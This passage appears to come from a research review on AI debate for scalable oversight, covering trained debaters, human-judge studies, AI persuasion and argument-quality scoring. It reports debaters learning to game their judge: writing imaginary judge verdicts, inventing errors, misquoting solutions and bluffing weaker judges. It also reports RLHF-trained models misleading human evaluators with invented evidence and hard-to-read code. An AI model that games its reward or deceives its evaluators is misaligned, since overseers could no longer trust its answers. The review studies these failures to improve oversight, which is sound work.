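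Players told to mislead kept doing so only where it was rewarded. At first the proposer sometimes revealed that its answer was supposed to be wrong, but it soon went back to solving the problems. The critic that faced the weakened judge was vague at first and missed obvious errors. It later claimed to find arithmetic mistakes that didn't exist, and the judge believed it.

An opponent changes which tactics work. With a critic present, the Gemini proposer no longer spoke for the judge or used the other exploits it had learned without one, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. A made-up critic who finds no fault is unconvincing when a real critic finds one. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that unsupported assertions look weaker beside an opponent's evidence. They add that if a low-effort tactic works equally well for true and false claims, rewarding it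 should not make the judge more accurate.

The slower training in the debate runs may also have helped, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because speaking for the judge was already widespread 30% of the way through training in runs without a critic.

Adding a rebuttal turn can bring a tactic back. With a weakened judge and a rebuttal, the proposer kept the exploits out of its opening solutions but used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic in its rebuttals. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

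The judge's ability affects how well bluffing works. At 60% of the way through training, a critic facing the standard judge claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, and almost all its valid objections were about copying mistakes. Many of the bluffs were still easy to check, because the critic misquoted a solution the judge could see. A program that compares quotations with the text, like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories, would catch these misquotations without doing any mathematics.

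Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on every question. If so, the same trick can earn reward on almost every problem in a batch, which would help explain how one habit spread to nearly all solutions.

### New skills or old habits

Most of these tactics look like existing habits that training made more common. Before its preference training, the Llama debater had imitated thousands of debate speeches, many of them full of quotations, so preference training strengthened an existing habit of quoting. The evolved strategies involved no learning in the model. Qwen3 argued bluntly in *CRAwDAD* without any training by the researchers, and the harsh critic in the experiment on MATH problems was also a Qwen3 model, so its hostility may be a tendency it started with that training exaggerated.

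Speaking for the judge is more likely to be a new behaviour, since ordinary solutions to mathematics problems don't contain imaginary verdicts. But the proposer's instructions mentioned both the judge and an opponent called Bob. In the example about the letters, the visible text also contains remarks about being legible enough to earn the reward, which read like private planning notes. One possibility is that the model's private reasoning already covered the judge's likely reaction, some of that reasoning slipped into its answers, and training reinforced this. The behaviour would then be new, but developed from an existing one.

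Agreeing first and attacking last looks the most strategic of the critic's tactics, because it leaves the proposer nothing to rebut. But the critic may agree at first simply because models often agree with correct solutions, and if the judge's decision depends mostly on the final speech, training would do little to change the first one. If the agreement is strategic, making the critic attack in both turns should lower its win rate.

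To show that a tactic is new, researchers would have to check whether the starting model already used it. If the starting model uses it in one solution out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training may therefore have selected a tactic the model already used, even if that tactic doesn't appear in 20 early transcripts.

### Removing the tactic and judging again

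A tactic that becomes more common during training may not help the debater win. It may be a side effect of another change that does help. Researchers could test this by removing the tactic from the transcript, keeping the rest of the content, and asking the judge for a new verdict.

Suppose researchers take 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions that include imaginary verdicts from the judge. The judge accepts 85% of the correct solutions and 70% of the wrong ones. After the researchers delete the imaginary verdicts, it accepts 80% and 40%. The tactic therefore raised acceptance by 5 percentage points for correct solutions and 30 for wrong ones, and removing it raises the judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 70%. Removing a tactic that informs the judge, such as quoting relevant passages, should instead reduce acceptance of correct solutions more than wrong ones and make the judge less accurate.

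The same figures show how much of a debater's improvement comes from the tactic. If its frequency rises from 5% to 95% during training and using it adds 20 points to the chance of winning, it accounts for about 18 points of the rise in the win rate. The rest must come from other changes, such as better answers or arguments.

The edit must not change anything else that matters to the judge. Deleting text shortens a speech, and judges tend to prefer longer ones, so some copies should lose the same number of ordinary words instead, for comparison. A program can remove bold type and capitals without changing the wording, but removing an authoritative tone means rewriting sentences, and someone has to check that the argument is intact. In a debate, later speeches may reply to the deleted passage. Editing only the last speech avoids this.

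No published study appears to have removed a tactic that a model learned through debate training and then had the same speeches judged again. Several experiments have come close, but they tested changes that the researchers chose themselves. The Llama debater study added fake verdicts to speeches, Khan and colleagues stopped debaters from quoting the story, and Liu and colleagues inserted fallacies and jargon.

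Deleting an invented quotation removes the critic's claim about the solution along with the tactic. The researchers could instead replace the quotation with what the proposer actually wrote and see whether the judge still accepts the objection.

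## Experiments with human judges and audiences

Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues all used model judges to measure improvement in their trained debaters. People may resist some tactics that fool a model, such as writing a solution in the judge's voice, and may be persuaded by others that don't affect it. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, people judged more accurately than models. Carro and colleagues report that debate helps people, but not weaker models, correct their judgements.

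### Debates written by people

In two experiments from 2022, debate did not help human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. They could always open the story, but did not have time to read all of it. They saw only the story in some rounds, the story and the quotations in others, and the story, quotations and arguments in the rest.

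Quotations made workers more accurate, but adding arguments did not raise accuracy further. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the incorrect answer. Each extra ten words in an argument also made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for the correct answer were no longer than those for the incorrect one.

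The writers of those arguments worked alone, so they could not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid professional writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study with only 16 judges could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstention, judges were wrong 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

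A year later, longer debates gave a better result. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used 19 people as both debaters and judges. Twelve of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. After each round of speeches, the judge could comment or ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue in exchange for a small score penalty. The researchers also ran consultancies, and repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

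| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, but the same few people judged all of them and some questions were repeated, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

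#### Why the results differ

Longer exchanges and more skilled debaters are the obvious explanation for the different results, but the studies also made different comparisons. In the 2022 experiments, judges who saw no arguments still saw the quotations that both writers had chosen, so the experiments tested whether prose adds anything to evidence. Michael and colleagues hid the story, which left judges with almost no evidence without the debate. Their baseline was consultancy, in which a lone advocate defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate could beat that baseline simply by showing the judge evidence for both answers. Debate may well beat consultancy even if the debaters' prose adds little to their quotations.

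Later results with model judges and with people make length a less likely explanation. Arnesen and colleagues found model judges equally accurate after one speech per side and after two, and Khan and colleagues found that letting people question the debaters made no difference. But neither group used debaters as practised as the New York students, and skilled debaters may make better use of a second round.

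#### Skill and deception

Khan and colleagues found that, with model judges, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The experiment also gives a rough test of this pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with human debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. These changes fit the pattern, but neither is statistically significant, and people differed from GPT-4 in more than skill. In debates, for example, GPT-4 gave the judge only about a third as much new quoted text per round as people did.

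GPT-4 was also bad at defending false answers. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Debate training could make a model better at defending false answers, so judges' accuracy with an untrained model is weak evidence of how accurate they would be after it has trained.

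The researchers also classified the mistaken verdicts in human debates. In 46% of them, the debater with the correct answer had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in only 8%, or two of about 25 mistaken verdicts. This small sample suggests that eloquence was not the main cause of error with these debaters, but they had argued in only dozens of sessions, far fewer than the thousands that reinforcement learning provides.

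### Training on approval without an opponent

A model trained on a stand-in for human approval can then fool real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model to score well with a program that imitates human ratings. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, but they did not supply the reward during training.

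The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to answer story questions and defend its answers, and Deepseek-Coder 7B to write programs. For the story questions, they tried one reward from a model that imitated earlier human judgements of arguments about such stories, and another from a model of general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

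Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the story answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group assessed 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
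|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise did not come from a change in which questions it failed. The judges also did not make less effort. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

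The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself within an argument. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges therefore relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and misled people far less when it was wrong.

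#### A flaw in the story experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the setup made it nearly impossible for the model to succeed honestly on the story questions. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

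They then repeated the experiment with general preferences as the reward, using the full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the lack of a reasoning step also affected the original result.

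Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three settings. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should see so little of the story.

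The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training still stands. The flawed setup is also closer to consultancy than to ordinary RLHF, since the reward model was given only one side's argument about a text it could not see. The main difference from consultancy is that a consultant can read the text. Training the models to get high scores from an automatic judge also made their arguments more persuasive to people who took no part in the training. This gives some reason to worry that tactics learned against a model judge will carry over to people, at least when nobody argues back.

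### Changing attitudes is not the same as winning verdicts

Much of the research on persuasion by language models measures attitudes. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, then talk to a model and rate it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

Experimenters can mark a verdict on a story question right or wrong, but they can't mark a policy opinion that way because it has no correct value. Suppose a conversation moves someone from 40 to 55 on whether the government should build more nuclear power stations. The experimenters can measure the 15-point change and check the model's claims, but they can't say whether the person is now closer to the truth. Even if every claim is accurate, the conclusion may be unsound, because the model may have left out everything that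 supports the other side.

The two measures can also give different results. A judge whose confidence in an answer drops from 95% to 55% would still give the same verdict, while a drop from 52% to 48% would reverse it. A model could therefore shift attitudes by several points on average and change few verdicts, or change many verdicts with a much smaller shift if many judges start near 50%.

#### More persuasion and less accuracy

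Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured attitude change and the accuracy of claims separately. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, the newest from early 2025. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

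The conditions that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive of eight instructions told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the others.

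One of their methods closely resembles the best-of-N selection in debate experiments. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how a reply would change someone's attitude, then had a model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to persuade most. On open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a significant gain in persuasion. Among open models with the same chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

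False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims was not positively related to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. More likely, models persuade by making many claims and get more of them wrong as they make more.

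In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, a conversation contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A listener in the most persuasive conditions therefore heard about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 overall. A listener who could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones might end up better informed.

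#### Debate champions and canvassers

People apparently can't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders and fact-checked claims by both. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

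The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had paid time for research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved attitudes compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the models moved them.

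| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude change | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares the debaters with models in the same study. By that measure, the models led by 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

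Each persuader in these experiments talked to a listener alone, so the results show that models are stronger as lone advocates, but not who would win if a debater argued against a model. Much of the models' advantage came from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

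That restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so their effects cannot be separated. Across 13 groups of persuaders, however, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Debate experiments often limit both sides to speeches of 100 words or so. These results suggest that such limits remove much of what makes current models persuasive in conversation. If so, people who use a debate-trained model without a limit could find it far more persuasive than the judges did.

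A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects on attitudes had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In debate training, the reward depends on the judge's verdict at the end of the debate, so an argument that persuades the judge only briefly would be rewarded as much as one with a lasting effect.

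### Testing trained debaters on people

None of the persuaders in these human studies had learned through reinforcement learning to beat an opponent. Michael and colleagues used people and an unmodified GPT-4, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for winning approval, with no critic, and both Hackenburg studies had models talk to listeners one to one. Kirchner and colleagues had people check the work of a model trained to fool a verifier, but again nobody pointed out the errors. The evidence on lone advocates is fairly worrying, but debate is supposed to work because an opponent can challenge what each advocate says.

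None of these studies has people judge debates from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Cross-play, in which the two versions debate each other, would show whether the model had become more persuasive to people. Self-play, in which each version debates a copy of itself, would show whether people's verdicts had become more accurate. The judges would not know which version they were reading. They should also read each version arguing alone, since training could make a model more misleading when it argues unopposed, even if debate verdicts improve.

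Detecting small effects would require many verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues found a 4-point gain in accuracy with their model judge. An experiment with human judges would need about 1,730 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 79%, even if every verdict were independent. Detecting a rise from 75% to 85% would take about 250 on each. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in roughly six months, but their debaters wrote every speech during the session. Judges reading finished transcripts would work much faster, and Khan and colleagues' result suggests that little would be lost if those judges couldn't ask questions.

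A smaller experiment could use existing transcripts. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained often misquoted solutions that the judge could see, and their weakened model judge accepted the misquotations. Showing people the same solutions and critiques would test whether they check the quotations against the originals or accept them as the model did.

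## Scoring argument quality and coherence of reasoning

A judge can reach the right verdict because of a bad argument, as in the programming debate about random walks, where the winning critique had a real counterexample but faulty arithmetic. Checking the verdict against an answer key doesn't reveal the bad argument, and moral dilemmas and policy questions have no answer key. To find out whether debate training improves reasoning, researchers therefore have to score the arguments themselves and make sure the score isn't just another measure of persuasiveness.

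### Three kinds of quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) surveys existing theories of argument quality and combines them in one taxonomy with 15 dimensions: an overall rating, three main qualities and eleven narrower criteria. Wachsmuth and colleagues also published 320 arguments annotated on all 15 dimensions.

An argument has logical quality, or cogency, if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion; rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, if it can persuade its audience; and dialectical quality, or reasonableness, if it helps to resolve the disagreement. The taxonomy includes local and global versions of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. The local versions concern the argument's own premises, and the global versions concern its place in the wider discussion, including whether it rebuts objections.

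Effectiveness measures persuasion by definition, although two of its criteria, clarity and arrangement, also make an argument easier to check. Cogency doesn't measure persuasion, at least if raters apply it as intended. Reasonableness partly does, because global acceptability depends on what the audience will accept. A premise can have good support and still fail to convince a particular reader. In an example from Wachsmuth's lecture slides, *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, one person cites a police study that found no correlation between refugee numbers and crime, and the other asks why he should believe the police. None of the eleven criteria measures whether the conclusion is true.

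### Scoring one argument

Suppose that a town is debating whether to ban cars from its high street. An opponent of the ban has pointed out that when the town closed the road last spring, a festival was drawing the crowds. A shopkeeper replies:

> I have run a shop on this street for thirty years, and every morning I watch children dodge the traffic. When we closed the road last spring, my takings doubled. A permanent ban will double trade for every shop here. Nobody drives to this street anyway, and once the ban puts all those drivers on buses, our children will finally breathe clean air.

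The table scores this invented speech from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Criterion | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency: local acceptability | Are the premises worth accepting? | 2 | The takings are easy to check, but the speech itself mentions traffic on a street where "nobody drives" |
| Cogency: local relevance | Do they bear on the conclusion? | 3 | Trade, safety and clean air all matter to a ban |
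| Cogency: local sufficiency | Are they enough to justify it? | 1 | One shop's takings during a festival can't show that every shop's trade would double |
| Effectiveness: credibility | Does the speaker establish authority? | 3 | Thirty years on the street |
| Effectiveness: emotional appeal | Does it engage the audience? | 3 | Children in danger |
| Effectiveness: clarity | Is the language correct and unambiguous? | 3 | Short, plain sentences |
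| Effectiveness: appropriateness | Do the tone and language suit the topic? | 3 | Right for a public meeting |
| Effectiveness: arrangement | Does it have a good structure? | 3 | It moves from experience to evidence to a hopeful ending |
| Reasonableness: global acceptability | Will the audience accept it? | 2 | Parents may, but drivers probably won't |
| Reasonableness: global relevance | Does it advance the discussion? | 2 | It adds safety and air quality, but nothing about the festival |
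| Reasonableness: global sufficiency | Does it rebut the counterarguments? | 1 | It ignores the objection |

The shopkeeper's scores average 2.0 for cogency, 3.0 for effectiveness and 1.7 for reasonableness, and 2.4 across all eleven criteria. Suppose a duller speaker says the takings did double, but the festival probably brought in many of the customers, so the town should close the road for an ordinary month and compare. This speaker might get full marks for cogency, 11 out of 15 for effectiveness and 8 out of 9 for reasonableness. The overall average would be 2.5, barely higher than the shopkeeper's, although the cogency average would be a full point higher. Because five of the eleven criteria measure effectiveness, a single average hides most of the difference in reasoning.

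The taxonomy also has no separate criterion for contradictions. The shopkeeper's claim that nobody drives there lowers the speech's score by one point out of 33, under local acceptability.

### Ratings, comparisons and trained scorers

The simplest scoring method is to give a rater one argument and ask for a number. But raters use scales differently. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and the step from 1 to 2 may mean more than the step from 4 to 5. Language models can also give such ratings. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating system in which a model grades how well a speech uses each type of argument, after seeing examples of poor, general, good and excellent use. The model's grades correlated with experts' grades at 0.64.

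In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two arguments and picks the better one, so raters don't need a shared scale. A Bradley-Terry model can then turn many such choices into a ranking. The method takes more judgements than rating each argument once, and the scores are only relative, so the best argument on a topic may still be poor.

Researchers can also train a small program to predict human ratings. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2020) trained scorers for the 15 dimensions using eight types of feature from an argument's text. The scorers were moderately successful on most dimensions and seemed to do worst on rhetorical quality. Signs of subjective language were strong predictors. The arguments also had a length bias, which weakens the result because a scorer could have learned to reward length. A scorer that sees only the text also cannot look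 up whether a premise is true.

### Rebuilding a human ranking from model comparisons

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested whether comparisons by models can reproduce a ranking by people. They used Webis-ArgQuality-20, a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, which comes to about 22 comparisons per argument for each quality. The test had four steps:

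1. A model reads two arguments on the same topic and answers "A", "B" or "Tie" for one of the three qualities.
2. It repeats each comparison three times, and the majority answer counts. Without a majority, the result is a tie.
3. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a ranking, with a tie counting as one win for each argument.
4. The researchers compare this ranking with the one from the crowd workers.

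They tested 12 open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. They gave each model three prompts. One only defined the quality, another added three examples for each topic, and the last instructed the model to think through the taxonomy's narrower criteria before answering.

Llama 70B with examples gave the best result, a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores. Its Kendall's coefficient was 0.33, which means it put about 66% of pairs of arguments in the same order as the human scores did. The examples came from the human labels that the model was supposed to predict, but they can't explain much of the result, because the correlation without them was 0.44. Having the model think through the narrower criteria gave a correlation of 0.465.

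The model did about equally well on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, with correlations of 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no quality was harder to judge than the others. The correlations could also be similar because the crowd workers, the model or both gave much the same answer to all three questions, based on a general impression of each argument. In that case, a "logical quality" score would reflect a good deal of rhetoric. Correlating the three human rankings with one another would help to settle this.

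The results look weaker for individual comparisons. Llama 70B gave the same answer as the crowd worker for 53% of pairs. Random answers matched 36%, and always answering "A" matched 47%.

Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so random answers should score zero, but in their results random answers score 0.29 and always answering "A" scores 0.41 to 0.44. Their 0.49 is therefore not comparable with kappas from other studies. The crowd workers chose "A" for about 47% of pairs, "B" for 40% and a tie for 13%. If the model had used each answer as often as the crowd workers did, 53% agreement would give an ordinary kappa of about 0.22, which is low.

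Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Llama 70B with examples and Mistral 7B with the plain prompt both gave the same answer in all three runs for every pair, but Mistral 7B matched the crowd workers on only 27% of pairs, fewer than random answers did.

Models also agreed with one another much more than with people. The rankings from Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 70B had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.48 with the human ranking. Noise in the human labels could explain part of this gap, because only one crowd worker judged each pair. If noise explained all of it, and the two models agreed only because both tracked true quality equally well, each model's ranking would have a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality, and the human ranking only 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 seems low for a ranking based on 22 comparisons per argument, so the models probably share some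 preferences that people don't have. A second set of human comparisons would show how noisy the first was.

### Rubrics for debates

Scoring a debate is harder than scoring a single argument, because a speech may depend on what the opponent has already said. Researchers have written several rubrics for language models to apply. *Debatrix* (2024) describes a judge that goes through the speeches in order and keeps its earlier analysis. *InspireDebate* (2025) introduced a score called InspireScore. The organisers of the 2025 Touché competition on debating systems chose four maxims of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice as their rubric. Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar entered six language models as both debaters and scorers (*DS@GT at Touché*, 2025).

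| Rubric | What the model reads | What it scores | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InspireScore | Speeches from a debate | Subjective appeal, logic and factual support | Correlations on average 44% higher than Debatrix's |
| Debatrix | All speeches in order, with notes on earlier ones | Argument, sources and language, with a comment on each speech and an overall result | Lower than InspireScore in the same test |
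| Touché maxims | A topic, an argument and the reply to it | Quantity, quality, relation and manner | F1 of 0.51 to 0.64, against 0.67 for accepting every reply |

#### InspireScore and Debatrix

The 44% figure comes from 100 debates by a small Llama model. Three people with debating experience rated both sides of each debate. A relative improvement of 44% doesn't show how good the score is, since it could be a rise from about 0.30 to 0.43 or from about 0.60 to 0.86. All the speeches also came from one model, so the test doesn't show how well the score works for comparing different models.

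InspireScore scores logic and factual support separately, which is useful because a fluent model can produce coherent speeches with little factual support. Li, Wang and colleagues used it to score debate speeches that three models wrote without access to sources. GPT-4o scored 0.94 for logic and 0.23 for factual support, and the other two showed the same pattern. When the researchers supplied material from past debates, factual support rose to about 0.6 for all three models, while logic hardly changed for two and rose by 0.05 for the third.

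The logic score has little room to improve, however, because even the unaided models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. Subjective appeal, which includes emotional appeal, clarity and arrangement, makes up a third of the total InspireScore, so a debater could raise its score by becoming more persuasive without reasoning any better.

The Debatrix scores in the same study show which side did better but not whether either side argued well. In each match between two debating systems, the two scores on every criterion add up to 2 (for example, 1.26 and 0.74 for argument). If debate training improved both sides equally, the scores would not change.

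#### The Touché maxims

The scoring prompt defined quantity as giving enough relevant information and evidence, and quality as reasoning soundly from accurate, well-supported claims. It defined relation as answering the opponent's actual argument, and manner as using clear and respectful language. Manner is close to clarity and appropriateness in the taxonomy, while quality includes most of cogency as well as factual accuracy.

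In the official test, the models predicted whether human annotators had marked each reply as meeting each maxim. A baseline that accepted every reply had a higher F1 score than all six models. F1 emphasizes finding the positive cases, which favors a scorer that accepts everything, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were useless.

Their results on the maxim of quality are more worrying. Only 24% of all the replies met it, compared with 15% to 18% of the replies that the models accepted, so the models would have done better by picking replies at random. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66% of the replies that met the maxim and roughly 95% of those that didn't.

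The scorers may have misjudged quality partly because they preferred longer and more polished text. The organisers' simple debating system met the quality maxim in every reply, while the language models met it in 2% to 31% of theirs, so about half of the replies that met the maxim came from the simple system. In a small test by Miyaguchi and colleagues, the simple system's replies averaged 23 words, compared with 44 to 57 for the language models. The annotators may also have applied an unusually narrow idea of quality, in which case the scorers' errors are weaker evidence of how well they recognise good reasoning.

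### Testing whether the reasoning holds together

A model or a person can give a persuasive speech a high score for logic without checking any of its steps. A coherence test breaks the work into smaller questions:

1. Split the speech into premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion.
2. For each inference, assume that the premises are true and ask whether the conclusion follows.
3. Compare each quotation or figure with its source.
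4. Compare the speaker's claims with one another, including claims from earlier turns.
5. List the opponent's objections and mark each one as answered, conceded or ignored.

The shopkeeper's speech fails the inference test when it generalizes from one shop's takings to every shop's trade. The figure for the takings might pass the source test if the shop has records. The claim that nobody drives there contradicts both the traffic and the drivers who will switch to buses. The shopkeeper also doesn't answer the objection about the festival. None of these three faults depends on how well the shopkeeper speaks.

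Some of these tests don't need a language model. Khan and colleagues used simple text matching to verify quotations from stories. This shows whether a quotation is genuine, but not whether it supports the claim. Tests that compare every pair of claims for contradictions can produce many false alarms. A debater who makes 30 claims creates 435 pairs to check. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it will report about four contradictions in a consistent speech. Unless someone reviews the flagged pairs, the test will penalise speakers who make many claims.

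Li, Wang and colleagues automated part of this process. They prompt a model to restate an opponent's speeches as simple relations, such as "A causes B" or "A supports B", without the rhetoric. They use two more prompts, one to arrange these relations into a chain of reasoning and one to find contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisation. In a debate on whether young workers should challenge workplace culture, an opponent said that questioning the existing system would only cause disorder. The method flagged the assumption that questioning must lead to disorder.

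Their system uses the detected flaws to write rebuttals. Removing the component that detects flaws and summarises the debate lowered the system's InspireScore for logic from 0.954 to 0.875, so the component seems to help the system write more coherent speeches, at least according to a model scorer. The result does not show how many of the reported flaws are real or how many flaws the component misses, and a researcher would need both figures to use the component for grading.

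The system also labels the type of argument a speech uses, such as an appeal to an expert, an analogy or a claim about consequences. Its labels agreed with experts' labels with a kappa of 0.72. Knowing the type makes the inference test more specific, because each type has its own critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, one question is whether the expert works in the relevant field.

Restating an argument can also introduce errors. A model may drop a qualification and make a careful claim look reckless, or add a missing premise without marking it and make a bad argument look sound. A sensible check is to have people compare a sample of the restatements with the original speeches before trusting the scores.

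An argument can pass every inference test and still reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise, which is why the source test is separate. In the silver theft example, the case against the innocent cook would pass most of the inference tests.

### Debating for and against a model's own beliefs

On questions without a correct answer, researchers can measure persuasiveness with verdicts and argument quality with a separate rating, then check whether the two agree. Carro and colleagues did this in an October 2025 study and found that the two measures disagreed.

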